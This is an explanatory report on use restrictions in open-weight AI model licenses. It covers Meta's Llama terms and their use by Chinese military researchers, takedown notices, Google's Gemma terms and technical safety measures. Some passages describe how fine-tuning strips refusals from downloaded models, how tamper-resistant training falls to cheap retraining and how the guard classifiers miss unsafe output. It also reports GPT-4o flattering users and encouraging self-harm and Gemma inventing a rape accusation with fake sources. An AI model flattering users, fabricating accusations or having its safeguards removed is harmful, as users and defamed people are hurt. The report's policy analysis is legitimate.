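# Use restrictions in open-model licenses: enforcement, deterrence, liability and technical safety work

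## Open-weight models, licenses and acceptable-use policies

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are available for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware and some freely available software can then run the model without the developer's help. Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) publish language models this way, and Stability AI does the same with its image model Stable Diffusion. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training data or training code. Many of the models also come with limits on use, which open-source software by definition does not have.

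A model's license is the legal text that sets out what people may do with its files. Some developers include a list of prohibited uses, such as fraud, harassment or weapons. Others choose a standard software license with no such list and rely on work they did on the model before release. Many combine a list with pre-release work. People disagree about whether a written prohibition has much effect on someone who already has the files.

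### What changes after the download

A company runs a hosted model on servers it controls, and users reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The host can monitor how people use the model, slow down or cut off a customer, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. None of these controls work on a downloaded copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out.

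*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers also cannot make anyone install a correction.

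The developer's inability to see how people use downloaded copies matters at least as much for the license. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, notes that a developer can neither detect patterns of abuse in those copies nor trace a given misuse back to its source. A developer that wants to act on a breach of its terms must therefore first hear of it from someone else, such as a journalist or a researcher. The developer can still see a modified copy that someone uploads to a public site or sells access to, and the site can take it down, but neither is possible for a copy on a private machine.

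### How a host enforces its rules

Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API give an idea of what is lost with open weights. Automated systems scan traffic for violations such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, and Google staff may manually review a project that keeps showing suspicious activity. For this purpose, Google keeps prompts, any added context and outputs for 55 days. It may email the customer to ask about the use, temporarily limit or suspend access, or, in serious cases, permanently close the account. Google describes a similar mix of automated and human review for its AI products more broadly. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict the product or the whole Google account after repeated ones, and lets users appeal.

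Even a model's host does not see everything. Google Cloud, which serves businesses, may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers who have signed a master agreement, and others can apply to opt out. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. How closely a host monitors use is partly a commercial decision, which developers can't make for weights that users have downloaded.

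The same model can fall under both regimes, depending on how it is accessed. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4 under a permissive license and also offers the model through its AI Studio API. In the thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum, a hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked what the rules allowed and was told that Google's terms of service and list of prohibited uses applied because the hobbyist was using the API and had not downloaded the weights.

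### Licenses with and without prohibited uses

A permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, puts no limits on what people use the work for. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) was written for software, long before anyone released a large language model. It grants a copyright license to copy, modify, distribute and sublicense the work, and a patent license to make, use and sell it. Both are worldwide, free of charge and perpetual, and the license describes both as irrevocable, with one exception for the patent license. Anyone who redistributes the work must include the license, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may put their own terms on their modifications, so a company that builds on an Apache-licensed model can add a list of prohibited uses for its own customers.

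Under Apache 2.0, the licensor accepts very little responsibility. Section 7 provides the work "AS IS", without warranties, and leaves users to judge whether it suits their purpose. Under section 8, no contributor is liable "to You" for damages, except where the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. "You" means the person who took the license, so section 8 does not cover claims by third parties, such as the victim of a scam that someone ran with the model. A license can cover that gap on paper with an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the developer's losses if a third party sues. Apache 2.0 requires one only from redistributors who choose to offer a warranty, support or similar commitments of their own, and only for claims that arise from those commitments.

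The Apache license can end in only a few ways. A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent license for that work. No clause lets the licensor terminate the license because it objects to how the work is used. Using an Apache-licensed model for fraud may well be a crime, but it does not breach the license.

A use-restricting license, by contrast, grants rights to a model only for uses it does not prohibit. For example, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, prohibit users from breaking the law with the model or using it for any purpose on a separate Google list.

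Such a list is called an acceptable-use policy, and it can be part of the license or a separate document that the license refers to. Hosted services also have acceptable-use policies. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is about a page long and prohibits four groups of uses: dangerous or illegal activity; attacks on the security of services; sexually explicit, violent or hateful material; and deception. Some entries are specific, such as those on malware and on tracking people without their consent. Google may make exceptions, for example for scientific or artistic work.

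Because users can pass open models on to others, licenses that restrict use often include a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The Gemma terms, for example, require a distributor to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the use of Gemma or of a model built from it. The clause therefore also covers derivative models, which are made by modifying a released model, merging it with others, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples).

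Some licenses restrict who can use a model instead of what it can be used for. A hosting clause, for example, requires companies above a revenue limit to make a separate deal before selling access to the model. Older licenses had similar terms. The license for Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, required anyone who wanted to offer the model through an API to apply for permission, and Alibaba's license for Qwen-VL restricted firms with more than 100 million users. These terms can matter a good deal to a cloud company, but they don't affect whether an individual uses the model to write phishing emails.

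### Klyman's 2024 survey

The most complete survey of what developers prohibit is *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a Stanford study that collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, more than two years ago. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main models. Klyman read the policies line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions.

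| Prohibited content | Policies that name it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

The low figure for weapons counts only explicit mentions. All 30 developers also prohibited illegal content in general, which includes much of what a weapons clause would cover. More developers named misinformation than child sexual abuse, which Klyman reads as a sign that some of them were responding more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm.

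Open developers prohibited slightly more uses than closed ones, an average of 24.5 against 20. The number varied much more within each group, and among open developers it ranged from 6 at the Technology Innovation Institute to 44 at Meta and Stability AI. Part of the gap between the averages may also come from the sample, because the open average excludes the many open developers that had no policy. Mistral and xAI, for example, released Mixtral-8x7B and Grok-1 under plain Apache 2.0. Many open developers had also copied their lists from Responsible AI Licenses, a family of ready-made licenses with standard restrictions. Klyman's remaining explanation is that a developer that cannot enforce its policy against individual users loses little by making the list longer.

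The survey found very little about enforcement itself. An earlier post by Klyman, with the same title, drew on Stanford's 2023 index of company transparency, in which 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and 2 of 10 gave users any justification when they did. In the later paper, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some high-level details of enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users received a justification. The two sets of figures don't show a trend in practice, because the later one covers different companies, which were filling in reports at the researchers' request. Both sets measure disclosure, not the number of bans or lawsuits. Google did disclose that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

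Companies have shown little sign of becoming more forthcoming since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had dropped from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69. They had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. What happens to models after release was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

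### Technical safety work

An acceptable-use policy sets rules for how people use a model, while technical safety work is the data filtering, safety training and testing that change or measure what the model itself will do.

Data filtering removes hazardous material, such as detailed texts on dangerous pathogens, before training begins. It is one of the more durable measures because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, although a user can still give the model a textbook and ask questions about it. Safety post-training, which follows the main training run, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It is much easier to undo, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. Researchers have therefore tried tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards slow and expensive to remove. Casper and colleagues report that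 the best methods withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in outside tests. They add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer retrains its own model for harm to see how dangerous others could make it. The test protects people only if the results inform the developer's decision about whether to release the weights, which it can still withhold at that point. Staged release gives the developer more time to decide. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete.

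Many developers also supply guard models, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Anyone with the main model's weights can run it without a guard model, so guard models mainly help people who want to deploy the main model responsibly.

### What would count as evidence

The effect of use restrictions comes down to four questions, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Recorded actions, such as lawsuits, terminated licenses, takedown requests and public warnings, can show whether developers enforce the terms. A lack of recorded actions would not fully prove inaction, since a lawyer's letter can settle a matter privately. But enforcement that nobody hears about can do little to deter others.

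The best evidence on whether the terms deter misuse would be a comparison of misuse between similar models under different terms. That comparison is hard to make because models also differ in popularity, ability and how easily people can modify them. Klyman expects companies to comply because they fear legal risk, and observes that most users have no interest in producing prohibited content. Klyman is probably right about most users, but a policy does not deter people who would not have misused the model anyway.

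The clauses show what a developer has asked its users to accept. Only court rulings can settle whether they shift liability, especially against an injured person who never agreed to them.

If license terms take the place of technical safety work, developers with stricter terms should do less safety filtering, training and testing than developers with permissive licenses. If companies with stricter terms also do more safety work, the likelier explanation is that large firms have both lawyers and safety teams.

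## Meta's Llama license and its use by Chinese military researchers

Meta released Llama 2, the first Llama model it offered to the general public, in July 2023 with a custom license and a list of prohibited uses. It kept that arrangement for later Llama releases, including the newest generation, Llama 4, in April 2025. Meta wrote a new license for the open weights it released in October 2026, but the older terms still apply to the Llama models. In August 2026 Meta changed only the web addresses in the Llama 3 license, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

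Meta's executives call Llama open source, but Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes "a bespoke commercial license". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argues that the Llama licenses don't meet it, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the release.

### What a Llama 4 user agrees to

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of the model. Under Meta's terms, a person who uses a colleague's copy has accepted the agreement without clicking anything. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Unlike Apache 2.0, the license does not state that this right is perpetual or irrevocable.

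Anyone who distributes the model must include a copy of the agreement, a requirement that functions as a flow-down clause. They must also display the words "Built with Llama". If they distribute another model that they trained using Llama or its outputs, its name must begin with "Llama".

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the license makes part of the agreement, lists the prohibited uses. Users may not break the law or violate other people's rights, with examples ranging from terrorism and child exploitation to malware, harassment and practicing medicine without a license. They may not use the model for activities that risk death or injury, such as work on illegal weapons or drugs. They also may not use it to deceive people, including through fraud, disinformation, fake reviews or passing off the model's output as human. Users must tell their own customers about known dangers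 and may not connect Llama 4 to tools designed for unlawful content.

Some of these bans cover ordinary, lawful businesses. The policy prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing the city of Burlington's grid. The company may not use Llama for that, regardless of which certificates it holds.

The military exclusion is similarly broad. It covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything under US arms-export rules or US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The text makes no exception for any country, or for harmless military work such as paperwork. However, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and their partners to request exceptions, and considers each request individually.

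Another clause prohibits any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, it covers a user who trains the refusals out of Llama 4, even if they do nothing else wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the release, because the license allows modification and Meta tells developers on the download page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Neither the license nor the policy defines the difference between tailoring safety measures and removing them.

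Two other terms restrict who may use the model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse for any reason. The threshold applies only to user numbers at release, so a startup that later grows past it keeps its rights to that version. When the clause first appeared in the Llama 2 license, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. That still seems the best reading, because a company's size has little to do with how dangerous its use would be.

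The acceptable-use policy also withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole generation. It does not look like a safety measure, because Meta says a company based elsewhere may sell products containing the models to EU customers and may even have staff in its EU office build them. Meta is probably concerned about European regulation, although it gives no reason in the policy.

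If a user breaches any term, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. The license sets no notice period and gives Meta no way to check that the model has been deleted. The user must also indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model, even if they have complied with the license.

### The download form and the reporting address

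To download Llama 4 from Hugging Face, users must log in and fill in a form with their full legal name, date of birth and organization. Meta warns that incomplete answers may block access. The form gives Meta a record of who accepted the terms, which could help in a dispute with a known company. It does much less to prevent misuse, because the instructions mention no identity check and the license lets users pass copies to people who may never see the form.

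Meta confirms that it cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so it relies on reports. Its acceptable use policy gives an email address, LlamaUseReport@meta.com, for reporting violations and unlicensed use, and lists separate channels for model faults, risky outputs and security bugs. It does not commit Meta to answering a report, investigating it or publishing the result.

### What changed after Llama 2

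| Term | Main purpose | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on military use | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on removing safety measures | Safety | No | Yes |
| Separate license above 700 million monthly users | Competition | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on using outputs to improve other language models | Competition | Yes | No |
| "Built with Llama" label and naming rule | Branding | No | Yes |
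| No multimodal rights for EU licensees | Regulation | No | Yes |
| Termination for any breach | Enforcement of all terms | Yes | Yes |
| Indemnity | Protection from lawsuits | Yes | Yes |

Meta's most important safety addition is the ban on removing safety measures. Neither the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* nor the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* contains this ban, so users of those models could remove the refusals without breaching any specific clause. After Llama 3, Meta also added the references to biological and chemical weapons laws and the clause on outside tools.

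Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and asked for credit instead. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) introduced the EU exclusion and has the same label and naming rule as Llama 4's license.

In July 2026 Meta removed the 700-million-user limit and the EU restriction on multimodal models from its hosted API terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). The change did not affect the license for the downloaded weights. It suggests that neither restriction was meant to address dangers from the models, since Meta was then willing to sell access to the customers it had excluded.

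### ChatBIT

The best-known breach of the Llama terms became public on November 1, 2024, when Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They reported on a June 2024 paper in which six Chinese researchers described a chatbot called ChatBIT. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

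The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command. They wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the tool was in service.

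Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the work had achieved much, calling the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that most models are trained on. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were building on a model Meta had already trained and didn't need enough data to train one from scratch.

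Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company that the United States links to the PLA, wrote it. Another paper described Llama as a tool for processing police data. All of this evidence comes from papers the users themselves wrote, so it would not include similar work that researchers kept quiet about.

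Reports differ on which Llama model ChatBIT used. Pomfret and Pang identified it as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. The February model was the original LLaMA, which also had a 13-billion-parameter version, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* gives the base model as Llama-13B. If the model was the original LLaMA, Meta had offered it only to approved applicants under a noncommercial license, and the military ban in the Llama 2 policy would not have applied. Anyone who wanted to sue would first have had to establish which model the researchers used.

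### What Meta could have done

When Reuters asked about the papers, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also told Reuters that it took measures to prevent misuse, but there is no public record of any action against the researchers.

If the base model was Llama 2, Meta had a few other options, though none would have got the weights back from a Chinese military institute. It could have announced that it was terminating the license, which would have obliged the researchers to delete the model. It could have sued in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the license, but the institutes did not reply to Reuters and might also have ignored a lawsuit. It could also have sent takedown notices to any site that hosted ChatBIT, but Pomfret and Pang described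 academic papers, not a public download.

Meta could instead have changed its future releases, by going back to approving each applicant or by withholding the weights. It would have given up much of the benefit of open release, and might not have achieved much. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how closely Chinese and American AI scientists work together. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that enforcing the military ban "remains a challenge" because users can modify the models after release.

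Formally terminating the license would have taken Meta very little effort or money, and it would have shown other users that the company acts on breaches it hears about. A lawsuit may have been pointless.

### The exception for the US military

On November 4, three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to the US military. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the models were available to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their contractors. He named Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and eleven other companies as partners. A Meta spokesperson said the company would also share the technology with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand), according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

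Meta is very unlikely to have arranged all this over a weekend, since Clegg described work already under way, such as an Oracle project on aircraft maintenance documents. But the Reuters story may have affected the timing or tone of the announcement. According to an article published in Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that executives feared harsh regulation of open models and that the news about the PLA had heightened those fears.

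Some of the approved work closely resembled what the Chinese researchers intended. According to Clegg, Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. ChatBIT was intended to help with intelligence and operational decisions. The user's nationality and allegiance separated the two projects under Meta's rules, but the acceptable-use policy mentions neither.

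Meta made this change without deleting the military ban. Reports at the time, including Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), described Meta as approving use by particular agencies and companies despite the policy. Five months later Meta repeated the ban in the Llama 4 policy. On paper, the same clause applies to Lockheed Martin and the Academy of Military Science, but Meta has given Lockheed Martin permission to ignore it.

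Meta was within its rights to lift the ban for the US military, because the policy consists of promises that users make to Meta, and Meta doesn't promise anyone that it will enforce them. A company can reasonably want to help its own country's armed forces and not a rival's. But anyone who relied on the ban as a commitment to keep Llama out of warfare learned that Meta could lift it by announcing the change in a blog post.

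The exception is also some evidence that the ban had an effect. Large defense contractors have legal departments and a lot to lose from a public license dispute. They apparently wanted Meta's approval, or Meta thought they did, since it would otherwise have had little reason to make an exception. The PLA researchers used Llama without approval, so in this case the clause seems to have mattered most to the companies that Meta was happy to work with.

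### The takedown notices of 2023

Meta had responded more forcefully the year before, when users copied its model. On February 24, 2023, it offered the original LLaMA to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial license. It reviewed applications case by case, CyberScoop reported. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

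One of those requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), is public. OpSec Online, a contractor acting for Meta, sent it to GitHub on March 20. OpSec Online named a single repository, llama-dl, and asserted that most of other users' copies of it infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

OpSec's request was much easier to make than a complaint about ChatBIT would have been. OpSec relied on copyright and claimed that nobody could distribute LLaMA without Meta's written permission, so it did not have to show what anyone had done with the model. It could also send the request to an American company that had a procedure for handling such notices. With Llama 2, Meta gave everyone permission to distribute the model as long as they followed the license, so anyone sending the same notice now would also have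 to claim that someone had broken the terms.

Even so, the notices didn't stop the model from spreading. CyberScoop found it easy to get through various torrents, which let users send files directly to each other, so no website holds a central copy to remove. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", as quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to the public.

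### Known actions since then

The clearest public sign of enforcement since 2023 is a legal notice that a service provider acting for Meta emailed to the Heretic Free Software Project in May 2026. The notice concerned modified Llama models that the project was distributing. "Heretic" has become one of the labels for models without safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels, counting models from all developers.

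The project complied and removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It noted, with some sarcasm, that Llama trailed 168 other models on a popular leaderboard. It also set up a mirror with a German code host and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* gives much the same account.

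Both articles rely on the project's own statement, and neither reports which clause Meta invoked. Meta may have invoked the ban on removing safety measures, which would make this a rare case of a developer enforcing a use restriction against a named user. Its complaint could equally have been about copyright or about names and labels.

There is no public record of Meta suing anyone, or announcing that it had terminated a license, over a prohibited use of Llama. Meta may still have acted privately. The Heretic notice became public because its recipient publicly mocked it, but a company that received a similar email would have good reason to comply quietly, and Meta does not publish a list of such cases. Meta may also have refused requests for exceptions without this becoming public.

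### Llama 4's safety work

Besides restricting use through the license, Meta filtered the training data to reduce child-safety risks, then used a mix of human-written and synthetic examples for safety post-training. It also wanted Llama 4 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Llama 3 and to sound less preachy when it did refuse. These aims are reasonable for a commercial product, but Meta published no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell from its figures how it balanced safety against refusing fewer requests.

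Meta released Llama 4 both as instruction-tuned models, which behave like assistants, and as pretrained base models, which have not had that training. Safety post-training is of little help with the base models, because a user who wants a Llama 4 model that has never learned to refuse can download one from Meta and train it further without first having to remove any safety training.

For testing, Meta used red teams, groups of specialists who try to get harmful behavior out of a model. It also used an automated method called Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which, as *The Llama 4 Herd* describes it, simulates attackers of medium skill over several turns of conversation. Meta paid special attention to three risks:

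- For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it tested whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack.
- For child safety, experts assessed what the trained model would produce, and Meta used their findings for further fine-tuning.
- For cyberattacks, it tested whether the model could automate attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities.

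Meta published a conclusion only for the cyber tests. It found that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but gave no scores to support this. For the weapons tests, it described the method but left out the result. The same page has two tables of scores for mathematics, coding, image understanding and other abilities. The page describes no worst-case fine-tuning test, which is a serious gap for a model that anyone can retrain.

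Meta also provides separate protective programs. Prompt Guard screens input for attempts to manipulate a model, Code Shield checks the code a model writes, and Llama Guard classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4, the version made for the Llama 4 generation, appeared on Hugging Face on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). That was 24 days after Llama 4 was released, and Meta's tests of the combined system had used the older Llama Guard 3.

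Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) gives results from an in-house test of how well the classifier judges a model's answers. Recall is the share of unsafe answers it caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged.

| Type of test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% |
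| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% |

The Llama Guard classifier missed nearly a third of unsafe answers in English and more than half in the other languages. Its predecessor did slightly better in those languages and worse in the other three tests. A developer who runs a public chatbot would still be better off with Llama Guard than without it, particularly if the main model already refuses most harmful requests. Meta acknowledges that attackers may be able to bypass the classifier.

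Llama Guard's categories also differ from the uses banned by the acceptable-use policy. It sorts content into 14 categories, including violent crime, child exploitation, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. One is for erotica, which the policy does not generally ban, but none is for military planning or espionage, which it does. A tool like ChatBIT that summarized intelligence reports would probably trigger neither the classifier nor the model's own refusals, because summarizing a report is an ordinary task.

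## Google's Gemma terms and their replacement by Apache 2.0

Google first released Gemma, its family of open-weight models, in February 2024 under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses. On April 2, 2026, it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no such list. Google thus dropped its restrictions for a whole generation of models, whereas Meta kept its restrictions and exempted selected users from one of them. Because Google described its safety work on models both with and without the restrictions, a rough before-and-after comparison is possible.

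The old terms still cover Gemma 3 and earlier models. Google last modified them on April 1, 2026, the day before it released Gemma 4, and added a line directing Gemma 4 users to a separate license. The main clauses match those of the March 2025 version.

### What the old terms prohibit

The terms incorporate a separate list, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Users may not use Gemma, or let others use it, to:

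- generate content that violates anyone's rights, including copyright;
- carry out or assist dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism, drug synthesis, phishing, malware, harassment or tracking people without their consent;
- mislead people, for example by impersonating someone, passing off the model's output as human or generating defamatory content;
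- generate sexually explicit content, unless it has a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose.

The policy does not mention weapons or military work, so Google would have found it much harder than Meta to call a tool like ChatBIT a breach.

Some of the bans could cover ordinary businesses. One entry prohibits automated decisions in areas such as finance, employment, housing and insurance, so a lender that used Gemma to sort loan applications might be in breach. But Google put this entry under the heading about content intended to mislead, so the lender could argue that it applies only to deception. Another entry prohibits content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", which could cover an accurate but unflattering job reference. The policy also prohibits attempts to get around safety filters, with no exception for researchers testing them.

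Google reserves the right to update the policy, but neither the policy nor the terms specify whether an update binds people who have already downloaded a model. A user could argue that the agreement covers only the policy as it stood when they accepted it, and Google could reply that the user accepted a policy that could change. A company planning to build a product on Gemma would have to allow for either outcome.

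If a user breaches any term, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete Gemma and every derivative model, including ones the user paid to fine-tune. Another clause preserves Google's rights even if Google delays using them, so a company could not safely assume that years of inaction meant Google had accepted its product.

The terms are otherwise milder than Meta's. They set no limit on the size of companies that can use the model and don't require users to indemnify Google.

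### Derivative models and synthetic data

The flow-down clause also covers hosted models, because Google counts offering a model through a website or API as distribution. A shop that runs a Gemma chatbot on its site must therefore include Google's restrictions in its terms of service and give third-party recipients a copy of the Gemma agreement. Distributors must also mark any files they have changed and include a short notice file if they share the weights.

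The Gemma terms' definition of a derivative model is unusually broad. It covers modified versions of Gemma and also models made by distillation, which means training another model on Gemma's outputs so that it performs similarly to Gemma.

If a startup has Gemma write 100,000 customer-service conversations and trains its own model to imitate them, the new model is a derivative under the Gemma terms, even though it contains none of Google's weights and may have a completely different design. The startup must pass Google's restrictions on to its customers.

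The conversations are not derivative models, and Google claims no rights in them. The startup could publish them as a dataset, and someone else could train a model on it without knowing where the text came from. The definition also depends on purpose, so a developer who mixed a little Gemma text into a large training set without aiming to match Gemma would seem to fall outside it. Google would have great difficulty proving the source of the data or the purpose of the training from the finished model alone. Apache 2.0 has no clause about models trained on a work's outputs.

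### Remote restriction

In the Gemma terms, Google reserves the right to restrict use "(remotely or otherwise)" if it reasonably believes that the use violates the agreement. This clause covers downloaded models as well as hosted ones, but Google can carry it out only on the hosted ones.

A host can refuse a prompt because the prompt has to reach its servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run them offline in a third-party program such as llama.cpp, so Google never receives a request it could refuse. To block a use, Google would have to build a program that checked for permission each time, and anyone with the weights could run them in a different program.

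"Or otherwise" might cover slower methods that depend on another company's cooperation, such as asking Hugging Face to remove a modified model or asking a cloud company to cut off a customer.

Google had some control over downloads but made little use of it. To download *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, one version of Gemma 3, from Hugging Face, users must log in and accept Google's license, after which "requests are processed immediately", so nobody has time to review an applicant. The Gemma 4 page has no such step.

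### The withdrawal from AI Studio

An episode in late 2025 showed the difference between controlling access to a model and controlling its weights. On October 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma, when asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, had invented an accusation and supplied links to news articles that did not exist (Blackburn, 2025). She had raised a similar fabrication about the activist Robby Starbuck at a Senate hearing the day before. She asked Google to explain the failure and to "shut it down until you can control it".

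The next day Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available through the API. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google said that AI Studio was for developers, that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it wanted "to prevent this confusion". Nusca (2025), in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*, quoted Google as adding that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use".

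In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She was right about that, because anyone who had downloaded the model could still use it. Google had closed only one website, which shut out everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. VentureBeat advised developers to keep local copies of anything they relied on.

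Her other claims are weaker. Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, reported that only the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, gave the false answer. That model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which counts against her charge of political bias. The 200 million downloads she cited covered every Gemma model ever released.

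Google's figures support Castro's explanation that the model was too small to know the facts. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the one-billion-parameter model scored 2.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 10% for the largest Gemma 3 model and 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Such a low score explains why the model got the answer wrong, but not why it made up an accusation instead of declining to answer. Blackburn had a fair point that Gemini did not do this.

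The Prohibited Use Policy bans defamatory content, but it didn't help here because the ban applies to users, and a person who asks a sincere question isn't trying to defame anyone. The fault was in the model, and Google makes users "solely responsible" for the model's output. Google didn't need the remote-restriction clause either, since it owned the website.

### The move to Apache 2.0

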